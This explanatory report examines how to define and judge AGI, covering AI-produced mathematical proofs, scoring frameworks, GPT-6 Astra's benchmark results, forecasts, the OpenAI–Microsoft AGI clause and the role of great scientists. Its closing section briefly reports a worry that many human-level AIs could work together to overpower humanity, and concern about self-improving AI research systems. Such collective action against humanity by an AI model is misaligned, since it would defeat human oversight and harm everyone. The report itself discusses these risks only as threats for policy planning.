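*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) argues that something is a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. By that definition, Alpöge and Claude had not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis when they released the code. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) makes the related argument that theorems are only the residue of mathematics and its real product is human understanding.

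They may be right about why mathematics is worth doing, but their argument doesn't show that the machine lacked ability. Human mathematicians took many years and tens of thousands of pages to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. No one person had understood the whole proof, yet hardly anyone concluded that its creators were bad at mathematics.

The lack of understanding makes originality harder to judge. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants his field to put less emphasis on being first and more on digesting proofs. He says the most valuable part of digesting a proof is giving the result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Until someone does this for the Riemann hypothesis, it will be hard to say how much of the 17 million lines is new thinking and how much is laborious use of known methods.

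### Depth without breadth

AI can now do mathematics that only the greatest experts, if anyone, could have been expected to do. This is strong evidence against the claim that machines cannot reach such depth. The evidence holds however the credit disputes end, because OpenAI's October results alone include problems that leading specialists had failed to solve for decades.

Mathematical genius doesn't guarantee a mathematician's ordinary skills, such as writing clearly. Moshkovitz says the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture is so badly written that people can't read it without help from AI, and that its citations are often irrelevant. A good graduate student would write a clearer paper. Claude's account of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to post it. Its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less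 than ½.

AI can excel in one field before it becomes competent across many, so people who expected it to become an ordinary all-round worker first and a genius later may have had the order wrong. How much one great strength should count when judging whether an AI is generally intelligent is a separate question.

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to AlphaGo's Move 37. Thomas Wolf, who considers Move 37 only a good student's answer, could accept the comparison and still be unimpressed, because someone else had set this question too. But many of the greatest mathematicians spent years failing to answer it, so "good student" now has to include people almost everyone would call geniuses.

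### Why mathematics may be special

In mathematics a computer can check the answer. Suppose a model's attempts at a proof succeed only 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If a reliable checker is available, the model can keep trying until one attempt passes, and nobody has to read through 500 arguments to find the five or so that are correct. Developers can also use the checker in training, rewarding a model for each correct proof without asking a human to mark it.

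Until recently this advantage was limited, because translating an ordinary proof into code that a computer can check took experts a very long time. AI can now do much of the translation. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. A startup that translated the classification of finite simple groups says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

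Few other subjects let people check answers as quickly and reliably as mathematics does. Software tests may miss a fault. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and can't try 500 treatments on one patient. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything that people can definitely test. If so, progress may be fastest in programming and slower in work such as history or diplomacy, where experts disagree about what counts as a right answer.

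Mathematical problems also come already stated. Henry Wilton, another mathematician who responded in Proofs and Prompts, describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries. OpenAI could give its model 4,000 of them because people had already decided which questions were worth asking and stated them precisely. In physics, by contrast, a great discovery may first require someone to abandon accepted assumptions, as Einstein did.

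Mathematicians must also decide "what the good conjectures should be in the first place", as Nicholas Williams points out in the same collection. None of the 2026 results described here tested whether AI can do that. Researchers could start by mixing new conjectures from a model with conjectures by people and seeing which ones mathematicians choose to work on when they don't know the source.

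## Combining strengths and weaknesses into a verdict

It is hard to grade a system that proves theorems like a great mathematician but forgets what its user said last week. Reaching a single verdict requires deciding how much the mathematics should count and whether it can make up for the forgetting. Researchers have suggested adding up scores for different abilities, comparing each ability separately with people's, and looking for one weakness that would disqualify the system.

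### Adding up ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores. The procedure in *A Definition of AGI* works like this:

1. Divide cognition into ten abilities and give each one 10 points, so that a perfect total is 100%.
2. Divide each ability into narrower ones. The ten points for storing long-term memories, for example, consist of four for linking things together, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for remembering exact details.
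3. Give the system tasks of each kind, such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation.
4. Add up the points. A total of 100% means that the system is AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't fix the questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. Two careful graders may therefore reach different totals. These are the published scores:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
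|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 is now an old model, but the project's website gives scores only for these two.

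The ten mathematics points cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-5 already had all ten, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. This ceiling is reasonable for a definition based on a well-educated adult, and it also prevents a system from reaching 100% on mathematics alone. But someone who thinks an AGI must match the greatest experts can't use this score to check whether a system does, because a good calculus student and Emmy Noether would both get ten out of ten.

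Giving every ability ten points doesn't quite make them count equally, because one defect can lower the score for several abilities. GPT-5 lost six points for vision and three for visual working memory because of its trouble with images. It also lost two points for working out hidden rules. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) suspect that this was due to poor perception rather than poor reasoning. On a visual IQ test, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text. Images may therefore account for about 11 of the 43 points GPT-5 lost.

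### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Adding up the scores lets a point gained on one ability make up for a point lost on any other. Taking the minimum rates a system by its weakest ability, so strengths elsewhere can't raise the result. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, falls between these two rules. Under it, raising one score from 1 to 2 helps as much as raising another from 4 to 8.

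For GPT-5, the three rules give:

average = (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3) / 10 = 5.7

minimum = 0

geometric mean = (9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

The same ten scores put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI by an ordinary average, but at zero by a geometric mean. The zero for storing memories causes nearly all of this gap. The geometric mean of the other nine scores is 5.8, close to their ordinary average of 6.3.

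Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the average exaggerates progress because general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area. He uses a family of averages that includes all three rules:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The *s* terms are the ten scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls far below zero. For example, scores of 100 and 25 combine to give 62.5 when *p* is 1, 50 when it is 0 and 40 when it is −1. Fourati calculates the result for every value of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages them.

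GPT-4 gets 7% on this measure and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati used slightly different scores for GPT-5, which add up to 58%.) He also considers what would happen if a model's memory storage rose from 0 to 3 out of 10 and nothing else changed. Applied to the scores above, that change has these effects:

| Rule | GPT-5 | With 3 points for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% |
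| Fourati's measure | about 24% | about 54% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% |

Giving GPT-5 even a poor long-term memory would more than double its score on Fourati's measure. That increase may be right if the lack of memory was holding back everything else, but the formula is built on that assumption and can't be used to confirm it.

The measure also has a technical weakness in how it handles zeros. A score of zero causes problems in the formula, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of the full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 15%. A thousandth would give 31% and a billionth would give 8%, and nothing about GPT-5 makes one replacement more correct than the others.

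Fourati offers some outside evidence for the measure. It gives GPT-5 24%, which is closer than 58% to the model's scores of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. It gives GPT-4 7%, close to that model's 6% on another hard reasoning test. This is weak support, because a test's designers decide how hard to make it, and there is no reason to expect its percentages to match an overall score for intelligence.

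Scores under strict rules also depend heavily on how finely the judge divides the abilities. GPT-5 got 6 out of 10 for hearing and speech, but none of the points for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within that ability, the score falls almost to zero. The same rule would give a tone-deaf interpreter a score near zero for hearing and speech.

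A strict rule can't define general intelligence, because some people with disabilities would fail it. Someone who is deaf and doesn't speak would score zero for hearing and speech, so their minimum and geometric mean would both be zero. Even their ordinary total could not exceed 88%, because two of the points for working memory also depend on sound. Chen and colleagues' argument against standards that generally intelligent people fail applies fully here.

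In 1953, surgeons trying to cure Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed parts of his brain, and he could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. His IQ was still above average, and few people would say he had lost his general intelligence, but he needed care for the rest of his life. An AI with the same deficit could also be intelligent but unable to take over most jobs.

A judge can combine a total score with minimum requirements. British driving examiners do this. A learner can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but a single serious fault means failure. If a judge required at least 3 out of 10 in every ability, GPT-5 would fail only on memory storage, but with a minimum of 5 it would fail on five of the ten abilities. To avoid arbitrary minimums, a judge could set them at the level that nearly everyone in the chosen reference group reaches, and make exceptions for abilities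 that the job doesn't need.

It may also be possible to test whether a strength makes up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the name "capability contortions" to workarounds such as putting a whole project into a model's working memory because it has no long-term memory. They say this takes a lot of computing power and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. But people also rely on diaries and calendars. A judge could give the system a month-long project and compare its work with that of people with ordinary memories. If it did as well by keeping good notes, its lack of long-term memory would be a poor reason to fail it.

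### A percentile for each ability

The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues doesn't produce a total. It has three stages:

1. Test the system on each of ten faculties, using tasks that its developers haven't published and that an independent party has checked.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults who finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of those people that the system outperforms.

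The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Burnell and colleagues interpret three possible profiles. A system below the median in at least one faculty would probably struggle with some real situations. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many of them. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

Even the third profile wouldn't show that a system equals the greatest experts. In a sample of 1,000 adults, the 99th percentile is roughly the level of the tenth-best person, and the sample probably wouldn't contain an outstanding mathematician. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability. They considered requiring a system to match the top score in the sample, but it is hard to say how reliable that score is.

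They also say that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence. If "lags" means scoring below the median, most people would fail this test too, as the calculation with ten abilities showed. The profile is therefore more useful for describing a system's abilities than for deciding whether it passes.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any tools built into it, but they admit that the tools can spoil a test. If a system looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. The examiner also has to report how uncertain each result is, because an AI can do the same task well once and badly the next time.

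The framework hasn't yet helped much in reaching verdicts, because good tests for several faculties didn't exist when it came out in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, social cognition and executive functions such as planning.

### Searching for one ordinary failure

Shane Legg would decide whether a system is a minimal AGI by looking for failures. He describes the procedure in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025):

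1. Collect perhaps thousands of cognitive tasks, and find out how well people typically do each one.
2. Give them all to the system. If it fails any of them, it isn't AGI.
3. If it passes, give a team a month or two to find another cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system.
4. If the team finds one, the system fails. If it doesn't, the system is an AGI for most practical purposes.

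In an earlier interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg accepted that some weakness might remain after such a search. He thought it wouldn't matter in practice if people who made some effort to find it couldn't.

Legg's procedure resembles the minimum rule, applied to individual tasks. A system fails if it can't follow a film, however good it is at mathematics, and it can pass without being outstanding at anything. The search also suits machines with uneven abilities, because developers can't prepare for tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

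Taken literally, step 2 would fail almost everyone. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and a competent adult has a 99% chance of doing each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance of doing all of them correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. A fair version would give the system each task many times and compare its success rate with people's. It would also need a margin for luck, since a system exactly as good as people would still score slightly below them on about half of the tasks.

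The search in step 3 has a similar problem. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video and count basketball passes. About half of them didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. If machines designed the tests, they might consider this a shocking gap in human intelligence. The test in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* partly guards against this problem, since the judge can give the same surprise tasks to a human.

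### Had AGI arrived in September 2026?

In early September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, so Huang wasn't a neutral judge.

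The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. Perhaps the most impressive result was on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and goal, and plan how to win. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, had scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

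Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that they still fit. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even on its lowest reasoning setting. In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

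The right score to use depends on the purpose. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it is the same for all of them. The higher score is more informative about what Astra can do, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and nobody would make them play with only written notes. Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system also supports using the higher score. However, ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness too.

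Astra also compares well with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took to complete each level. With the better harness and the highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median includes only people who completed the level, so it is a somewhat higher standard than the typical player. Still, ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

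Astra's other results were more uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures are hard to turn into a verdict without human scores on the same tasks. The AutomationBench score would be excellent if experienced workers would get 35%, but poor if they would get 95%.

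The biggest uncertainty is about memory, learning from experience and long projects. Before Astra's release, Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI was worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Todd also wrote that AI struggled to learn from experience for longer than about a week and to deal with people trying to cheat it, and that frontier models couldn't beat a children's Pokémon game. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten one by July, so at least part of this list went out of date quickly, although beating a video game is weak evidence that a model can manage a contractor.

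This is how Astra compared with various standards in September 2026:

| Standard | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learn new games as efficiently as ordinary people | Met | Up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the better harness |
| Solve the same games with only its own notes | Missed | 62.7% |
| Show expert depth in one field | Met | 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath tier |
| Pass as human in conversation | Probably met | AGI Society cites results from earlier GPT models |
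| Score 100% on Hendrycks's ten abilities | Untested | The project has published scores only up to GPT-5 |
| Beat the median adult in all ten DeepMind faculties | Untested | Good tests were lacking for about half of them |
| Survive Legg's search for ordinary failures | Untested | Benchmark scores can't replace a long search |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown | The scores on work tasks include no comparison with workers |

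So Brockman and Huang could point to some striking successes, but the published evidence didn't show that AGI had arrived by any standard that rules out serious gaps. It didn't show that they were wrong either, because Astra might have passed some of these tests if anyone had run them.

### Common mistakes

A total score can hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no ability to store memories, so they recommend publishing all ten ability scores alongside the total. A pass mark of 95% would rule out such a system, because it allows a loss of only five points overall and so requires at least 5 out of 10 in every ability. Khoja, one of the paper's authors, forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model that reaches 95% by the end of 2028.

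**Adding up different systems.** AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is easy to mistake for Astra's because OpenAI announced it within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements. A company that has one model for mathematics and another for conversation doesn't necessarily have a model that can do both.

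**Searching for failures that no human is tested on.** The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He may well be right, and under Legg's procedure such a failure would count if adults could typically do the task too. But a judge should first give the task to a fair sample of people, because some tasks that look trivial to their inventor are hard for everyone else.

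People accuse each other of moving the bar for AGI after seeing the result. Marcus thinks Legg lowered it, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says Marcus raised it. Marcus helped to write Hendrycks's definition, but when Huang made his claim, Marcus referred to ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success at eight would be strong evidence of AGI. Three of the tasks are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery, so a system that managed the other seven would still have to match top experts at one of these three.

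Marcus and Brundage published their list in December 2024, before Hendrycks's definition and long before Astra, so Marcus did not invent a new standard to exclude Astra. But anyone who endorses two standards can cite whichever one the latest system fails, just as a company can cite whichever one its system meets. A judge can avoid this by publishing the reference human, the tasks, the permitted tools and the rule for combining the scores before testing begins.

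## Which decisions need ordinary experts and which need great ones

Whether to compare a machine with ordinary experts or great ones depends on the decision being made. A firm that wants to know when it can hire fewer accountants should compare the machine with ordinary accountants. A university deciding whether to train another generation of theoretical physicists should ask when machines will match the best physicists. The firm and the university could sensibly reach different verdicts on the same system.

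### Forecasts depend on the bar

The Decoder reported that in late 2025 Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. On that timetable, AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2034, depending on whether the term means minimal or full AGI. Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg had raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65%.

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who uses "AGI" for the more demanding standard, expected it within two to three years, which Kanchwala takes to mean about 2028 or 2029. That is earlier than the 2031 to 2034 that Legg's 2025 timetable implied for full AGI, although Legg's date may have moved since. Kanchwala also mentions Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who forecast in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. Amodei gave the same number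 of years as Hassabis, but he was counting from an earlier date and describing a different level of ability.

The wording of a definition can change forecasts even when the standard stays the same. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines that can do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through.

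Meeting a higher standard can't be more likely than meeting a lower one that it includes. If Legg gives minimal AGI a 65% chance before 2028, he can't consistently give full AGI a higher chance, though other forecasters can. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. The top of their range for the hardest standard equals Legg's figure for the easiest one, so definitions explain only part of the disagreement.

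These forecasts can also change quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gave the three forecasters' median dates for AI that takes over coding, which ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. By November, all three thought that AI would probably reach a harder milestone, overtaking the best human AI researchers, in 2027. Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Anyone who plans around such a date should also consider what happens if it is wrong by several years.

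### Contracts that mention AGI

For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI arrived. The definition in OpenAI's charter, based on "most economically valuable work", was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars.

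According to The Information, OpenAI would have achieved AGI under a 2023 agreement only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but they have little to do with the depth or breadth of a system's abilities. A popular chatbot with ordinary abilities might pass this test, even though a machine that proved great theorems might never earn that much.

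In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but they later dropped the idea. OpenAI (2026) announced the current terms on 27 April. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same.

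The timing spared the companies a dispute. Less than five months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI had arrived. Under the old terms, OpenAI could have formally declared this, and the panel would have had to decide whether to end Microsoft's exclusive rights. Companies that want a contract to account for rapid progress in AI would do better to tie its terms to dates, revenue or a named test with a named judge.

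### Planning for lost jobs

Todd points out that employers don't much care whether an AI system beats randomly selected people, because they hire specialists. They also rarely need the best specialist in the world. The system should therefore be compared with an ordinary worker in the same occupation, taking price into account. An employer might choose a bookkeeping system that is slightly worse than the median bookkeeper if it costs a fiftieth as much and someone checks its work for mistakes.

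People can also lose their jobs to a machine that can't do the whole job. If it takes over 60% of the work in an office of ten translators, four people can do the rest. The office will still need all ten only if lower prices lead customers to order two and a half times as much translation. A government that waited for AGI before preparing for unemployment could therefore start too late, even if it defined AGI by Legg's minimal standard. It would learn more by tracking particular occupations, as in Nils Nilsson's employment test.

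The higher standard matters for decisions with long-lasting effects. Someone who starts studying mathematics today may need ten years to become an independent researcher, and will want to know whether machines will do the work of the best mathematicians by then.

### Does science depend on a few great people?

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science has advanced largely through the work of astonishingly mediocre men. If he was right, machines as capable as ordinary scientists could do most of what science needs. The opposite view is named after Isaac Newton, who said he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

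Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's idea on physics in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work those papers cited. According to the science blog Nintil, physicists at the top nine departments made up 21% of the profession but received 60% of the citations, and physicists with at least one honorary award made up 26% but received 70%. Even papers of minor importance relied mainly on the work of eminent physicists. The Coles tentatively concluded that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

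Much larger studies have found the same pattern. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, examined about 870,000 papers from 2003 and 9.8 million references in them. In every broad field, the most cited 1% of papers referred to earlier top-1% papers more often than other papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the physical and social sciences. To check whether scientists were simply citing whatever was already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too recent for anyone to know how famous they would become, and the results hardly changed.

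However, citations are an incomplete record of who contributed. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no list of references, although he had certainly learned from other people. Papers also rarely cite the technicians who built the equipment. More importantly, citations show whose work scientists used, but not what would have happened without everyone else.

Stephen Cole later looked for evidence on that question and changed his mind. American universities hired many more physicists in the 1960s and then far fewer in the early 1970s. If the number of good physicists were fixed, the extra recruits should have been worse. In 1985 Cole and Garry Meyer found that the proportion of recruits cited by other physicists stayed about the same, so more recruits meant more good physicists. This doesn't show that most of the recruits were useful. Of those who started between 1963 and 1965, 45%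 received no citations in the study's two leading journals over 11 years, but universities apparently couldn't tell in advance which recruits those would be.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 outstanding life scientists who died unexpectedly. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover, so a great scientist is hard for close colleagues to replace. But *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, followed the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Collaborators published less in those fields, but other scientists published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

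So a field can do well after losing its star, perhaps because newcomers no longer hesitate to challenge that person's ideas. The newcomers may have been exceptional too, so this is better evidence that another great scientist can replace the star than that ordinary scientists can. Together, these studies suggest that a minority of scientists produce most of the influential work, and that this minority includes many more people than a few rare geniuses. Nintil estimates that it is perhaps 1% to 5% of working scientists.

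### A million ordinary experts

People can't copy a good scientist, but developers can copy a good AI. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI at an ordinary human level would be enough to transform the world. His case, together with his earlier writing on automated science, goes roughly like this:

1. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy. Whoever trains the first human-level AI can therefore run a huge number of copies, perhaps several hundred million for a year.
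2. The copies don't need schooling or sleep, and can all work on whatever their owner chooses.
3. If each can do the work of an ordinary researcher or engineer, together they can speed up science and technology, including the technology for running more copies.
4. The effect would be enormous even if no single copy were a genius.

Meta's Llama 3.1 allows a rough check of step 1. Producing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the computing power that trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens could produce about 47 trillion. A worker who thinks at 300 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would get through about 48 million tokens, so the model could do about a million worker-years of thinking. Karnofsky's number is much higher because he assumed a far larger training run, but even a million extra researchers would be a lot.

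Developers also have an advantage over the universities in Cole and Meyer's study. They can train several versions, see which one does the best research, and copy only that one.

The first objection is that additional research brings diminishing returns. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, progress per researcher had fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s, or roughly 5% a year.

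The economy's efficiency grew by about 1.6% a year in that period, so each 1% of progress made further progress about 3% harder. Let *A* be the level of technology, starting at 1, and *N* the number of researchers as a multiple of today's. If technology grows at a yearly rate of 0.016 × *N* / *A*³, then after *t* years

*A* = (1 + 3 × 0.016 × *N* × *t*)^(1/3)

With a thousand times as many researchers for ten years, *A* is the cube root of 481, or about 7.8. Reaching that value at the usual 1.6% a year would take about 130 years, so the larger workforce would make progress only about 13 times as fast. If the researchers also duplicated one another's work, so that a thousand counted as only 32 (roughly the square root), they would make about 58 years of progress in the decade.

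Diminishing returns on this scale weaken Karnofsky's argument but don't defeat it, because half a century of progress in ten years would still transform the world. But the calculation extends the trend far beyond the range anyone has tried. It also assumes that laboratories, materials and computing power grow along with the number of researchers. AI Futures Project expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit what additional coding can achieve in AI research. In biology, some experiments have to wait for mice to age, and adding researchers doesn't shorten the wait.

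The other objection is that some advances need rare insight. Suppose the quality of an expert's ideas follows a bell curve, and a great expert's average idea is two standard deviations better than an ordinary expert's. The great expert would have an idea four standard deviations above the ordinary average once in 44 attempts, and the ordinary expert once in about 31,600. It would therefore take about 720 ordinary experts to produce as many such ideas as one great expert. For ideas six standard deviations above the ordinary average, it would take more than 32,000.

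AI companies can already run agents by the thousand, as OpenAI did with about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem. But extra agents help only if their ideas differ, and in Chenglei Si's study only about 200 of an AI's 4,000 research ideas were distinct. Someone also has to recognise a good idea among thousands of poor ones. In mathematics a computer can check a proof, so large numbers of agents can make up for a lack of genius, but in theoretical physics recognising the right idea may require a great physicist.

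It is also unclear why great discoverers are rare. Nintil quotes the physicist Lee Smolin, who thinks perhaps two dozen theorists are pursuing their own ambitious programmes on the foundations of physics. Nintil also quotes Donald Braben, who counts about 300 transformative researchers in the twentieth century but thinks almost every serious researcher could have made a great discovery at some point. In his view, most of them lacked the courage to try and a little luck. If he is right, developers might achieve much of what great discoverers do by telling thousands of copies of an AI to pursue ideas that most scientists consider hopeless.

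### Great depth in one field

A machine can also have large effects if it is brilliant at one thing, even if it is useless at most others. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation, but it has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and biologists all over the world use the results. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for this work.

AI research is probably the most important case. An AI that is superb at it could build better AI, which might then become good at everything else. Todd thinks this could happen before AI can do most other jobs. Such an AI would need great depth, at least in deciding which experiments to run and what to learn from them, but it wouldn't need to understand films or recognise a frightened patient. It wouldn't be an AGI under most of the definitions in this report, although it might be the last step before one.

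### Milestones to use instead of AGI

For these reasons, some forecasters prefer milestones that describe particular abilities or effects. The AI Futures Project uses the first three milestones in this table. Todd discusses another alternative, transformative AI, which Karnofsky defined.

| Milestone | What it means | Depth needed | Breadth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company | That of the company's engineers | Coding |
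| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can do all the company's AI research | Top expert | AI research |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | AI equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work | Top expert | Nearly all cognitive work |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did | Whatever produces the effect | Whatever produces the effect |

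The first two are easier to judge than AGI because they refer to choices a company might face. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the automated coder milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a lower bar than the one in the table. AI alone would have to be more useful than people alone, but people might still improve the AI's work.

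Lifland and colleagues similarly say AI has reached the level of a superhuman researcher when a company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This makes clear which humans the AI is compared with. It also takes numbers and speed into account, so a company might reach the milestone with thousands of fast AI researchers, none of them as good as the best human.

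The third milestone is close to what people mean by an AGI that must match the greatest experts. It is a poor guide to unemployment, because most jobs would be at risk much earlier. The term "transformative AI" captures why people care about AI, but as Todd notes, it doesn't specify which abilities would cause the transformation. A court or regulator could therefore apply it only after the transformation had happened.

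### Planning for large risks

A government that wants to prevent a disaster should ask which abilities could cause one. Some may appear well before AGI. Karnofsky worries that a very large number of ordinary human-level AIs could overpower humanity if they worked together against it. Lifland and colleagues worry about the superhuman AI researcher. They think companies aren't on track to make such a system safe before it starts improving itself, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. They therefore want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

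Neither danger requires a machine that equals the greatest experts in every field. A law that applied only to such machines would take effect too late to prevent either. A law based on minimal AGI could also fail, because it wouldn't cover a machine that is brilliant at AI research but can't follow a film. Legislators could instead list several dangerous abilities and require precautions for any machine that has at least one of them.

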